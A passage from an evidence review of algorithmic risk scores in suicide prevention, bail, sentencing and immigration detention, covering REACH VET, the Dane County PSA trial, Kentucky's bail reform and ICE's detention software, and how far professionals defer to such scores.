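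A coordinator at each facility receives the list and notifies a clinician for each patient. The clinician must review the patient's care, consider improvements such as a safety plan or closer follow-up, contact the patient and record what was done. The conversation has no script. Matthew Miller, who directs suicide prevention at the VA, told Government Executive that the clinician tells the veteran they have been identified as being at elevated risk, offers help and asks what they would want. *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a presentation by McCarthy, one of the programme's evaluators, reports that staff tried to reach 43 per cent of flagged patients in March 2017 and 99 per cent by September 2021, and that 89 per cent of those attempts succeeded.

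The REACH VET model ranks patients well. Kessler estimates that the top 0.1 per cent account for 2 to 3 per cent of all suicides among VA patients, so their risk is 20 to 30 times the average. But *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction* found that only one in 2,000 flagged patients died by suicide (a positive predictive value of 0.05 per cent) and that the model missed 98.1 per cent of the deaths. Among veterans in trouble with the law, who have one of the highest suicide rates of any VA group, the positive predictive value was only 0.10 per cent. The VA uses the model to decide whom to telephone, but no hospital could justify detaining 2,000 people on these figures to protect one.

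### Fewer recorded attempts, but no measurable effect on deaths

It is hard to tell whether the calls help, because the software picks people out at a particularly bad time and many would improve anyway. To account for this, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, measured how flagged patients changed between the six months before the flag and the six months after. They subtracted the change among patients who ranked just below the cut-off. Then they ran the model on old records from 2014 and 2015, when no programme existed, repeated the calculation, and subtracted that result as well. What remains should be the effect of the programme. The study covered 173,313 people.

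Estimated this way, REACH VET led to slightly more completed outpatient appointments, about eight fewer psychiatric admissions per 100 patients, and more new safety plans. The share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt fell 5 percentage points more than it would have without the program.

The last result matters most, but it calls for caution. The fall was 5 points after McCarthy and colleagues adjusted for age and sex but only 2 points before, a large difference for such a simple adjustment. The method also assumes that outcomes in the groups would have followed parallel trends without the programme. For most outcomes, including attempts, the checks found small but statistically significant differences in the earlier trends. Nearly all the evaluators worked for the VA, and patients were not randomly assigned to the programme. The study is reasonable evidence that outreach reduced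 attempts, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

It found no effect on deaths. In the six months after being flagged, 0.28 per cent of patients died by suicide, against 0.25 per cent of comparable patients before the programme began. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) studied deaths again in a larger group, with up to two years of follow-up, in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*. Their main measure was a hazard ratio, in which 1 means no effect and a lower number means fewer deaths. For suicide, it was 1.18 after six months, 1.25 after twelve and 0.92 after twenty-four, and each margin of error included 1. At two years, the data were compatible with anything from about a third fewer suicides to about a quarter more.

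This doesn't prove that the calls save nobody. Dent and colleagues calculate that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10 per cent difference in suicides over a year. Suicide's rarity, which makes the predictions so poor, also makes it very hard to show that acting on them prevents deaths. The VA also lacks proof that the programme saves lives, although its former secretary David Shulkin told Government Executive that research had shown it does.

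Even the good results support the outreach more clearly than the model. The evaluations compare calls to flagged patients with no programme, so they don't show that the software picks the best people to call. Kessler thinks it doesn't, and told Government Executive that with the same money and effort, the VA would reach three times as many of the people who go on to die if it applied a different model only to patients who had recently been in hospital. His proposal follows from the arithmetic, because it starts from a group with a higher base rate.

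### The second version

The VA replaced the model with REACH VET 2.0 in June 2025. The Fuller Project, a news organisation, had reported in 2024 that the first version gave more weight to being a white man than to factors that mainly affect women. The suicide rate among women veterans rose by 24 per cent between 2020 and 2021, nearly four times the increase among men, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). The new version adds sexual trauma during military service and violence by a partner to the risk factors, and leaves out race and ethnicity.

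The new model also uses many more facts than the old one. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes 650 predictors and data on more than 7 million veterans. It reports that the model finds more of the people at risk and performs equitably across demographic groups. The summary gives no accuracy figures. Better ranking would make each call more worthwhile, but the base rate hasn't changed. Even if the new model were twice as good, it would still be wrong about 999 of every 1,000 patients it flagged in a month. Both evaluations of the programme's effects concern the first version.

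### Scoring who would benefit

Kessler's complaint is about finding the people who will die. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection that would apply even to a perfect model. A risk score estimates what will happen if nobody intervenes, but a judge or doctor needs to know what difference an intervention would make. Suppose bail would reduce one defendant's chance of rearrest from 40 to 38 per cent and another's from 20 to 5 per cent. The risk score ranks the first defendant higher, although bail would reduce the second defendant's risk far more.

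Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four groups. Some would not be rearrested with or without cash bail, and some would be rearrested either way. Bail would prevent a new arrest in the third group and cause one in the fourth, perhaps because a defendant who stays in jail loses a job. A high risk score can't show whether bail would prevent a defendant's rearrest. Their proposed "triage score" would give a value to each decision for each group, so it could count both unnecessary detention and crimes that bail would have prevented as losses.

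Nobody can observe which group a person belongs to, because the court either sets bail or doesn't, and only the outcome of that decision is seen. The researchers' trial in Utah included defendants whom the PSA would have recommended releasing, but whose judges had not seen its advice. Among them, 9.8 per cent of those released without cash bail were rearrested within two years, compared with 14.0 per cent of those who got cash bail. Bail may have led to more rearrests, or the judges may have set it for riskier people and even prevented some rearrests. To separate these explanations, Imai and colleagues compare defendants who looked alike to the judge. They can do this better than most researchers because Utah judges decided from paper files, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the files. They can then estimate the average value of a policy without knowing any individual's group.

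*Triage Score* sets out a method but does not build a score that a court could use. Someone would also have to choose the values, just as someone has to choose a cut-off.

For suicide, the data are a bigger obstacle. If it takes 1.4 million patients to detect a modest average effect of outreach on deaths, it would take far more to learn which patients benefit. Researchers could study suicide attempts instead, which are more common, but Dent and colleagues point out that people who die by suicide tend to be older, male and more likely to use lethal methods than those who survive an attempt. Help that prevents attempts may therefore do less for the people most likely to die. Spittal and colleagues suggest a more modest use for machine learning: identifying the risk factors a particular patient could change, such as heavy drinking. These factors are far more common than suicide, so the base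 rate is less of an obstacle. Spittal and colleagues leave open whether software would find them better than a clinician who asks the patient and the family.

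## How far professionals follow the scores

A risk score does little good or harm if professionals ignore it. The dispute over authority therefore depends partly on how much seeing a score changes what a judge, probation officer or clinician decides. People who think authority has shifted to the software expect a large effect, and defenders of the professional expect a smaller one. Most of the good evidence comes from American courts, where the effect seems to be modest. There is far less evidence from prisons and hospitals, where professionals may respond differently.

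### Why a high agreement rate proves little

The obvious measure is how often the final decision matches the tool's output. Dutch probation officers' ratings matched OxRec's category in 78 per cent of cases. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) cites a national survey in which 79 per cent of American judges said they always or often made decisions consistent with a bail tool's recommendations. Only 63 per cent said they always or often agreed with the scores, so some judges apparently follow a tool's recommendations without usually agreeing with its scores.

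As in the Dutch case, some of this agreement would have arisen without the tool. Professionals can also influence the score. Esthappan cites research on court officers who adjust the answers they enter until the tool's result fits their own assessment. An officer who did this every time would always match the score, even though it had no influence on her.

To measure a tool's influence, researchers need to know how often professionals would have matched its result without seeing it. The most reliable method is to calculate a score in every case but show it in only some, chosen at random. The two sets of cases then differ only by chance, so a large difference in decisions must come from showing the score. Where a trial is impossible, researchers can compare decisions before and after a policy change, as Albright did with Kentucky's recommendations. This is less reliable because crime, staff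 or the law may change at the same time.

### The trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial of the PSA in its bail court from mid-2017 until the end of 2019. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, believe it was the first to test how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions in real criminal cases. A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received a printout only for even-numbered cases. The printout showed the defendant's scores, a recommendation, and the facts about age and criminal record behind them.

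The judge mainly chose between a signature bond, which is a written promise to return to court, and cash bail, which the defendant has to deposit before going free. In every case, the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Sometimes the defence lawyer described the defendant's job, family and ties to the area, or the prosecutor added details about the arrest.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. The journal PNAS published the final version in 2025, but the figures below come from the October 2024 version, with percentages calculated from its case counts.

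| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the PSA's recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge set cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Judge set cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Judge set cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge followed 75.5 per cent of the recommendations, but this figure overstates the PSA's influence because the judge made the recommended decision in 69.9 per cent of cases without seeing any recommendation. Showing the PSA increased agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points either way. Full compliance would have increased it by about 30 points, so the PSA removed a little under a fifth of the disagreement.

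Other accounts of the trial have not made this distinction clear. Harvard Gazette (2024) reported that the judge rejected 30 per cent of the recommendations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) write in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms in court, that judges who received the PSA followed it 70 per cent of the time. In the October 2024 counts, those are the figures for the cases in which the judge never saw the PSA.

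Each group had 705 signature bonds in total because two shifts in opposite directions cancelled out. Imai and colleagues concluded from the same early data that the PSA had little overall impact. But judges who see a score can become harsher with some defendants and more lenient with others, and a court that monitors only its overall bail rate will miss both changes. Imai and colleagues also found tentative signs that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores.

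Scores may have the most influence in close cases. The Associated Press (2019) attended a hearing in Dane County for a defendant accused of punching a woman and taking her phone when she called the police. He had also missed a court date, and the lawyers argued over cash bail. Asmus, who was presiding, called it "a close call" and ordered a signature bond in line with the PSA. Some of the Dutch probation officers likewise said that OxRec could decide doubtful cases. One hearing can't show what Asmus would have done without the score, but if a tool mostly affected close calls, its average effect would be small, like the one in the trial.

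### What the full trial adds

Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) summarise the whole trial in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, and also found a modest but statistically significant shift towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, 45 per cent received a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58 per cent when it was not. Most of the difference was a rise in cash bail of $500 or less, from 19 to 30 per cent. The summary gives this score as an example, so the effect at other scores may well have been smaller.

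The shift made no significant difference to new criminal activity, missed hearings, days in jail or racial disparities. The share of defendants accused of new criminal activity was 28 per cent with the PSA and 27 per cent without it. Danser and colleagues tentatively suggest that this was because the PSA was poor at telling high-risk from low-risk people in Dane County and because bail itself deterred hardly anyone. They estimate that the bail decision would have changed the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of those arrested. The lack of effect on crime is therefore not evidence that the court ignored the scores.

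Ben-Michael and colleagues asked whether the PSA at least helped the judge identify who needed cash bail. As in New York, they could not observe some of the outcomes they needed. But because assignment was random, the share of people who would have behaved well on a signature bond should be about the same in both groups. If more of these people received signature bonds in one group, fewer of them received cash bail needlessly. The researchers could therefore compare the errors in the two groups without knowing how any particular person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. By this measure, the judge did about equally well with and without the PSA.

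Following the PSA in every case would have produced more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. The tool studied by Angelova and colleagues did better than 90 per cent of judges, but their study compared judges and tool at the same release rate. In Dane County, by contrast, the PSA system recommended cash bail in 36 per cent of cases, while the judge set it in about 25 per cent. Some of the extra unnecessary bail must therefore come from the rule that turned scores into recommendations, however good the scores were. A judge who followed only some of this advice may have been using it sensibly.

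According to Harvard Gazette, the trial's researchers analysed hearings held by a single judge, who may have been unusually sceptical or trusting of the PSA. The judge saw the PSA in half the cases and could have learned how it treats different kinds of defendants, then applied the same reasoning in cases without it. If so, the trial would understate the tool's influence. But the prosecutor and the defence lawyer also had access to the PSA whenever the judge did, so some of the effect may come from the judge granting the lawyers' requests rather than deferring to the score.

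### Judges who relied on the score less over time

The influence of risk-scoring software can shrink over time, whereas it should grow if the software gradually takes over professionals' judgement. Virginia introduced a sentencing tool in 2003 to steer low-risk offenders away from prison and jail, and Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied its effects in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024). *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes their study as showing that judges changed their sentencing at first but later relied less on the tool. Esthappan mentions a similar rise and fall in Kentucky, where judges used risk assessments less as officials' early support for them faded. Neither pattern shows whether the judges lost confidence in the tool or were just no longer reminded of it.

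Virginia's judges also departed systematically from the tool. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that they were lenient with young defendants despite their high risk scores. They may still have believed the prediction, since a judge can accept that a 19-year-old is more likely to reoffend than a 50-year-old and yet think that the younger man is less to blame or that prison would do him more harm.

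Stevenson and Doleac estimated in a simulation that if judges had followed the tool strictly, fewer people would have gone to prison or jail and reoffending would have risen slightly, but young defendants would have received longer sentences relative to others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the simulation tentative because it assumes that people in custody would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. Kleinberg and colleagues avoided this assumption in New York.

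The judges' other departures from the tool's advice are harder to defend as a group. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that married and employed defendants tended to get more lenient sentences than the tool advised, while Black defendants tended to get longer ones. Defenders of professional judgement can cite Virginia as proof that judges remain independent when given a score, but they also have to accept that racial bias may have affected how the judges used that independence.

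### A tool that judges ignored

Pennsylvania's judges took even less notice of their tool. Early in the pandemic, the state's criminal courts were told to consult the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which estimates the chance that someone will be reconvicted within three years of leaving prison. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other court officials and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the instrument. Some called it "useless" or "a waste of time". Others did not know that their courts were supposed to be using it, and one wondered how the information would arrive.

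Most of the judges wanted more data at sentencing, but even those who were enthusiastic about risk assessment dismissed this tool. More than half said they would have preferred more useful information, such as which treatments work best for people whose cases involve drug use. Many also worried about racial bias or about losing sight of the person in front of them, and one told Pruss, "I was elected to be a judge, not a robot." Pruss treats this distrust of algorithms as a secondary reason for dismissing the tool.

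The main problem was that the tool gave judges no risk score, only a recommendation to seek "additional information" about people at low or high risk. Campaigners, lawyers and academics had persuaded the state's sentencing commission to withhold the score after years of public hearings. Seeking additional information usually means ordering a background report from a probation officer. In some counties, including Philadelphia and Allegheny, these reports contain facts that a judge can learn by talking to the defendant. Elsewhere they already include a different risk score. A report can take 60 days, and a defendant who faces a short sentence may spend that time in jail. Following the tool's recommendation would have created work for the court and could have harmed the low-risk people the tool was meant to help.

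Pruss argues that tools like this waste public money and let politicians claim a reform that has changed nothing, and she sees the case as support for abolishing them. The commission's own early analysis also found no impact on sentencing. But Pruss's interviews can't show how judges would have responded to a version that displayed the score, so they provide little evidence about tools that do.

### Scores as justification

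A judge can also make up her mind first and mention the score afterwards. Between July 2022 and July 2023, Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts, 44 per cent of those who handled bail hearings there at the time. Court staff said that a hearing could last from 30 seconds to 15 minutes, and most often took about five.

The judges said they used the scores selectively. They cited a score to justify a punitive condition when it helped them reconcile conflicting pressures. They had too many cases and too few resources, the law required them both to protect the public and to impose the least restrictive conditions, and they could expect public criticism if a decision went wrong. In a court with five minutes for each defendant, a score gives the judge a reason that is quick to state and looks objective.

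Esthappan's findings don't fit either side's account very well. The judges in the study choose when the score counts, so they have not handed their authority to the software. But if a score makes a harsh condition easier to justify, it may change the result without changing the judge's opinion of the defendant. Interviews can't show how often this happens, because judges who found a score convenient may explain their decisions in the same words as judges who were persuaded by it.

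Authority may also move to someone else in the organisation. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites research by Brayne and Christin in a large urban police department and a medium-sized criminal court. Professionals there resisted algorithmic tools, and where the tools did become part of an organisation's work, discretion tended to move to less visible and less accountable parts of it. For example, an officer who decides how to record an ambiguous answer can affect the score before the judge sees it, and a study of judges alone would miss this kind of shift.

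### The overall effect in courts

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude in their review that risk tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions. Besides the evidence from Dane County and Virginia, they draw on a meta-analysis of 22 studies that found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending after courts and agencies adopted risk tools. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. In one laboratory experiment, people who saw an algorithm's advice changed their prediction in only 7 per cent of cases.

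The conclusion that scores have modest effects is well supported for the tools that researchers have studied. It counts against the critics' strongest claim, that a judge who sees a score more or less stops deciding. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also say that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance and that the results from Virginia should calm fears of automation bias, but these claims are less secure. They call the Dane County trial a null result, but the judge's decisions did change, although the error rate did not. A small average effect could also combine many cases in which the score changed nothing with a few in which the judge accepted it without thinking. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge that their search was not exhaustive and that the best studies cover only a few tools, nearly all in the United States.

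A shift of 5.6 percentage points is modest, but it matters in a busy court because it means about 56 more decisions match the tool in every 1,000 hearings.

### Prisons and mental health

Outside the courts, the evidence is much more limited. In Catalonia, prison staff can change the risk level that a tool called RisCanvi calculates for a prisoner. The frequency of these changes, like the Dutch figure of 78 per cent, can't show by itself whether staff defer to the tool.

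Two experiments in mental health compare clinicians under different conditions, but neither measures quite what the Dane County trial did. A 2025 trial at Vanderbilt University Medical Center tested two ways of displaying suicide-risk alerts. Clinicians acted far more often on alerts that interrupted their work than on alerts that appeared passively. The trial measured whether clinicians respond to a prompt. A clinician who responds by asking a patient about suicide may still reach her own view of the danger, and asking is a much smaller step than admitting the patient to hospital.

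The other experiment, from 2021, comes closer to showing automation bias. Clinicians chose antidepressants less well when a machine-learning system gave them wrong advice, so the advice affected the judgement itself. But choosing a drug differs from deciding whether someone is dangerous, because a clinician can usually change a prescription that doesn't help, whereas a psychiatrist who detains a patient never learns what would have happened at home.

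Neither experiment tests whether psychiatrists become more likely to detain a patient after seeing a high score for violence or suicide. Critics who say that software is taking over this decision are therefore extrapolating from other kinds of advice, and people who cite the court studies to reassure psychiatric patients are extrapolating just as much.

### What seems to make professionals defer

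The differences between these cases suggest that deference depends on how the score is displayed, the rules, the workload, the stakes and the professional's standing. Only the display has been tested directly. The Vanderbilt trial shows that the form of an alert affects whether clinicians act on it, and Kentucky's change of policy shows that adding a recommendation to a score can alter judges' decisions. Pennsylvania fits the same pattern, since judges there never saw the score, but its tool had so many other problems that the case is weak evidence about display.

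Compulsion obviously matters in Louisiana, where the parole board must reject any prisoner whom the score rules out. The effect of milder pressure is harder to judge. Dutch officers must complete OxRec and give reasons for departing from it, and the score substantially influences their ratings. In Dane County, the judge was free to ignore the PSA, and its influence was modest. But the two places also differ in their tools, professions and decisions, so pressure may not explain the difference. A fair test would require reasons from some officers and not from others doing the same job.

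Workload could plausibly affect how far professionals follow the scores, but there is little direct evidence from courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research on automation bias in which workload and thinking style affected how people responded to a system's advice, and the judges in Esthappan's study linked their use of scores to heavy caseloads. In Pennsylvania, however, busy judges had a reason to ignore the tool, because following it meant ordering another report. Whether following the tool saves work may matter more than how busy professionals are. Following OxRec does save work, because agreeing with it takes less explanation than disagreeing. Researchers could investigate this by comparing busy and quiet days in the Dane County records.

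High stakes could make judges rely on a score less, because they think harder about serious cases, or more, because they want support for the decision if it later goes wrong. In Dane County, the PSA mainly increased small amounts of bail, which might mean that scores more easily change decisions that seem minor to the court. But $500 is a large sum for many defendants, and the trial did not vary the stakes.

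The effect of professional standing is also untested, and this may be the most important gap in the evidence. Esthappan cites a study of a court where judges saw risk scores as a way of monitoring them and effectively ignored the scores. A judge with a secure position and legal authority over the decision can do that more easily than a probation officer, who has a manager, a compulsory form and, in the Dutch case, a training podcast that compared officers' judgement to a coin toss. Nearly all the good evidence concerns judges, who are among the professionals best placed to resist a score, so it probably understates how much scores influence people with less power to disagree.

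## Why decision-makers lean towards the cautious classification

A professional who thinks for herself about a risk score can still have reasons to prefer the stricter answer. If a judge releases a defendant and he commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but if she keeps him in jail, nobody can find out whether he would have behaved well. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article about bail in Kentucky, gives the example of Keith White, whom police arrested in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White couldn't pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. He has no way to prove that he would have harmed nobody if she had released him.

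This imbalance encourages *precautionary classification*, placing a person in a higher risk category than the evidence warrants because a missed danger has worse consequences for the decision-maker than a false alarm. The practice long predates software. Critics fear that a score on file makes it worse, while some reformers hope a score can give judges the confidence to release more people. A simple model of the decision-maker's incentives suggests that both could be right.

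### When a 5 per cent risk is enough to detain

Let *p* be the chance that a person will do harm if released, *L* the burden on the decision-maker if that happens, and *D* the burden on her of detaining him. These burdens might include criticism, a lawsuit, extra paperwork or a bad conscience. The burden on her of releasing him is *p* × *L* on average. If she considers only the burdens on herself, she detains him when *p* × *L* exceeds *D*, so her personal cut-off for *p* is *D* divided by *L*.

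| Situation | *D* | *L* | She detains above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| The tool recommends detention, and she would have to override it to release | 1 | 40 | 2.5% |
| The tool recommends release, which gives her cover | 1 | 12 | 8.3% |
| No recommendation, but she also counts the detainee's loss | 5 | 20 | 25% |

The numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured these costs for a real judge or psychiatrist. Only the ratio between them matters.

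In the first row, releasing someone who then harms somebody is 20 times as bad for the judge as detaining someone. Of every 20 people at her cut-off for detention, 19 would have harmed nobody. She would have the same cut-off even if she estimated risk perfectly and had no prejudice, so her caution isn't a forecasting error. A more accurate tool would help her tell who is dangerous, but it wouldn't change her cut-off.

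The last row shows that her cut-off depends heavily on whose losses she counts. If she gives some weight to the job or home that a detainee may lose, it rises fivefold, to 25 per cent. The row still leaves out what a victim would lose, which can be far more than a judge's reputation, so 25 per cent isn't necessarily the right cut-off for society.

The second and third rows together explain why a tool's designer has so much influence. With these numbers, the judge releases everyone below 2.5 per cent and detains everyone above 8.3 per cent, whatever the tool recommends, and follows the tool for everyone in between. If the designer raised the tool's cut-off from 3 to 8 per cent, she would release everyone between those two figures, even though her view of how dangerous they were had not changed. But if the designer raised it to 30 per cent, she would override the tool and detain everyone between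 8.3 and 30 per cent.

### Kentucky gave judges cover to release people

The 2011 reform in Kentucky allows a test of this reasoning, because the legislature added a recommendation to scores that judges could already hear. Albright uses a similar model that also allows for defendants who are released after paying bail. In her account, if a recommendation matters only because it conveys information about risk, this one should have changed nothing, since "release without money bail" conveyed only that the defendant's risk was low or moderate. If a recommendation reduces the blame for a release that goes wrong, judges should have become more lenient with low- and moderate-risk defendants and treated high-risk defendants as before, since the legislature made no recommendation for them.

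Albright examined about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. She measured how decisions changed for low- and moderate-risk defendants and subtracted the change for high-risk defendants, which should remove the effect of anything that influenced all cases alike. By this measure, lenient decisions rose by 50 per cent. She also compared defendants just below the cut-off of 14 points with those just above it, before and after the reform, and found a rise of about 40 per cent.

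However, the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the change could have come from judges who had previously ignored it. To estimate how often judges had already used the levels, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. She compared the jump in judges' decisions at that boundary before and after the reform, which suggested that they had already used the levels in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, she attributes a rise of 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases to the recommendation itself.

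Her other check looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges can easily see without a label that such people are low risk, yet lenient decisions for this group rose by about 15 percentage points.

Other accounts of the reform suggest it was much less effective. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, cite an earlier analysis in which the share of defendants released without money bail rose only to 35 per cent and then fell back towards its old level. The difference may lie partly in the samples. The same law told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which Albright excluded from both periods. As a result, the easiest people to release no longer came before a judge, which would hold down the overall release rate even if judges became more lenient with everyone else.

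Albright's results show convincingly that the recommendation changed decisions, but not that fear of blame was the reason. Some judges may have thought they ought to respect the legislature's wishes. The recommendation also made leniency slightly easier, because judges who departed from it had to give a reason, if only a couple of words. Albright does cite reports that, after attempts at bail reform in New York, judges there often said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to, a remark that clearly shows concern about who will be blamed.

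### Immigration officers lost theirs

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed its software in the opposite direction. Its officers use the Risk Classification Assessment, a software tool, to help decide whether to detain immigrants while their cases proceed. Until June 2017, the tool could recommend release, detention or referral to a supervisor. ICE then removed the release option and made the tool refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often, so it recommended detention in more than 90% of cases.

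Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions just before and just after the change. Releases, with or without a bond, fell from around 10 per cent of decisions to around 5 per cent. Officers overrode the tool only slightly more often once it stopped distinguishing the people it had previously recommended for release. If they had been using it only as a source of information, overrides should have risen much more. Supervisors also became more likely to reverse the releases that officers did order.

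In Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*, an agency spokesman said that deportation officers always make the final decision on custody. That was formally true, but it hardly answers the criticism of the software, because the change worked by influencing those officers.

ICE also altered the tool's flight-risk scores, and Hausman can't separate the effect of the new scores from that of the missing recommendation. Officers may also have taken the change as an instruction from a government that wanted more detention. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, a study of the New York City area, describes officers there as manipulating the tool to detain low-risk immigrants under a "no-release" policy. Officers already leaned towards detention before the software changed. According to Hausman, they overrode well over half of the recommendations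 to release and almost none of the recommendations to detain. The sudden drop in June 2017 suggests that the software also affected their decisions.

The two cases support the idea that a tool's recommendation can give officials cover for lenient decisions as well as cautious ones. Kentucky's legislators wanted fewer people in jail and ICE wanted more people in detention, and each got some of what it wanted by changing what the tool recommended. Recommendations therefore do not always push decisions towards caution. To find out which way a particular tool pushes, a critic should first ask who set its cut-off and what they wanted. In Kentucky, anyone could find the answer in the statute, but ICE made an equally important policy choice inside its software. Hausman suggests that agencies should make such changes as openly as any other change of policy.

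### Does the public really blame judges less?

If recommendations influence judges by protecting them from blame, the public should blame a judge less for a mistake when she followed the algorithm. Researchers tested this on Americans in two preregistered survey experiments, recording their hypotheses before analysing the answers. Each respondent read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decided alone, and in others she followed or rejected the advice of an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

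Following the algorithm didn't protect the judge from blame. In the first experiment, respondents blamed her about 9 per cent more when she had followed its advice than when she had decided alone, and about 6 per cent more when she had rejected it. The difference between following and rejecting was not statistically significant. Respondents also blamed the algorithm, but this didn't reduce the blame they placed on the judge. The second experiment, with 1,423 new respondents, found no significant differences. Many people seemed to expect a judge to use her own judgement, and to think that she had failed to do so if she relied on an algorithm.

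These results count against the simplest version of the theory, but much of it could still be right. Judges act on what they expect to happen, and they may wrongly believe that following the tool will protect them from blame. They also have less reason to fear the average citizen reading about an invented case than an election opponent or a newspaper looking for someone to blame. Albright mentions a district attorney in Milwaukee who faced calls for his removal after a man given low bail went on to kill. Critics said, among other things, that the bail didn't fit the risk assessment. In the survey, people who trusted experts most blamed a judge for rejecting the algorithm about a third more than people who trusted experts least did, so a judge's fear of blame may depend on who is likely to complain.

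Many professionals worry more about the people who review their decisions than about the public. An ICE officer's supervisor can reverse a release, and auditors may later examine the file. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* reports that the inspector general found too little justification for releases against the tool's recommendation in 71 per cent of sampled cases. Asking officers to explain such releases is reasonable, but if nobody examines needless detentions as closely, officers will learn that detention is safer for them.

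The blame explanation is plausible but unproven. A court could test it by putting the recommendation on the public record in some cases and giving it to the judge privately in others. If judges followed the recommendation more often when it was public, concern about blame would be the most likely reason.

### Which way professionals override

If professionals are generally too cautious, one might expect them to raise scores more often than they lower them. Studies of the LS/CMI (Level of Service/Case Management Inventory), a scoring tool that probation and prison staff use in Canada and elsewhere, fit this pattern. Officers who override the tool's risk category mostly move people to a higher one, particularly sex offenders. ICE officers' overrides are even more one-sided. Hausman also cites figures from Virginia, where judges rejected 57 per cent of recommendations to spare offenders prison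 or jail but only 27 per cent of recommendations against sparing them.

Elsewhere, the pattern is weaker or reversed. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, there were about ten overrides towards detention and nine towards release in every 100 cases. In Dane County, the judge who saw the PSA departed from it about 7 times in 100 to set cash bail and about 17 times in 100 to avoid setting cash bail.

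The direction of overrides is therefore a poor measure of caution by itself, because it depends on where the tool's cut-off lies relative to the professional's. A cautious judge will mostly override downwards if the tool is even more cautious, just as a lenient judge will mostly override upwards if the tool is more lenient still. Kentucky's judges could look harsh next to a rule that recommended release for 90 per cent of defendants, even as they were becoming more lenient.

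Some agencies allow overrides in one direction only. VioGén, the Spanish system for domestic violence, gives police a risk level for each woman who reports a partner or former partner, and the level determines how much protection she gets. Officers may raise the level but not lower it. The rule treats a missed danger as worse than a false alarm, which is easy to defend when a high rating usually leads to more police protection for a woman rather than the detention of a suspect. But the rule protects her only if an officer raises the level when the program has missed something. Men have killed women whose cases VioGén had rated as low risk. An officer who accepts a low rating can later point to the system, just as a Kentucky judge can point to the legislature, so deferring to a score doesn't always mean being cautious. OxRec's errors also produced ratings that were too low more often than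 too high.

Overrides can eventually change the tool itself. *The Human Factor*, a study of successive versions of ICE's software, measured how much more often officers disagreed with low-risk ratings than with high-risk ones. Where that gap was larger, ICE made the scoring in later versions more punitive. ICE had introduced the tool to reduce bias in detention decisions, but adjusted it to suit the officers it was meant to restrain. A new officer who follows such a score is following the habits of earlier officers, although the score looks like an independent assessment.

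### When a score changes how much risk matters

A tool may also make people more cautious without recommending anything. Green and Chen (2021) tested this with 2,140 members of the public in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. Half acted as judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial, and half as officials deciding on government loans for home improvements. In both settings, higher risk was a reason to say no, but there were also reasons to say yes, such as a defendant's liberty or the needs of people on low incomes.

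A score can affect a decision in two ways. It may change how risky somebody looks (*p* in the model above), which is its purpose, or how much risk the decision-maker will tolerate (the cut-off). To separate these effects, Green and Chen needed to know both what participants decided and how risky they thought each defendant was. But asking for a percentage before each decision would have made participants think harder about risk. The researchers therefore asked a quarter of the participants only for percentages and the rest only for decisions, and showed the score to half of each group. They could then compare decisions made with and without a score about defendants who seemed equally risky.

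The scores made participants' predictions more accurate, but they also changed how participants weighed risk. In the bail setting, participants who saw a score reacted more strongly as the perceived risk increased, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9 per cent. In the loan setting, they became more reluctant to lend at every level of risk and gave out 8.3 per cent less aid. According to GovTech, participants didn't seem to notice that their thinking had changed.

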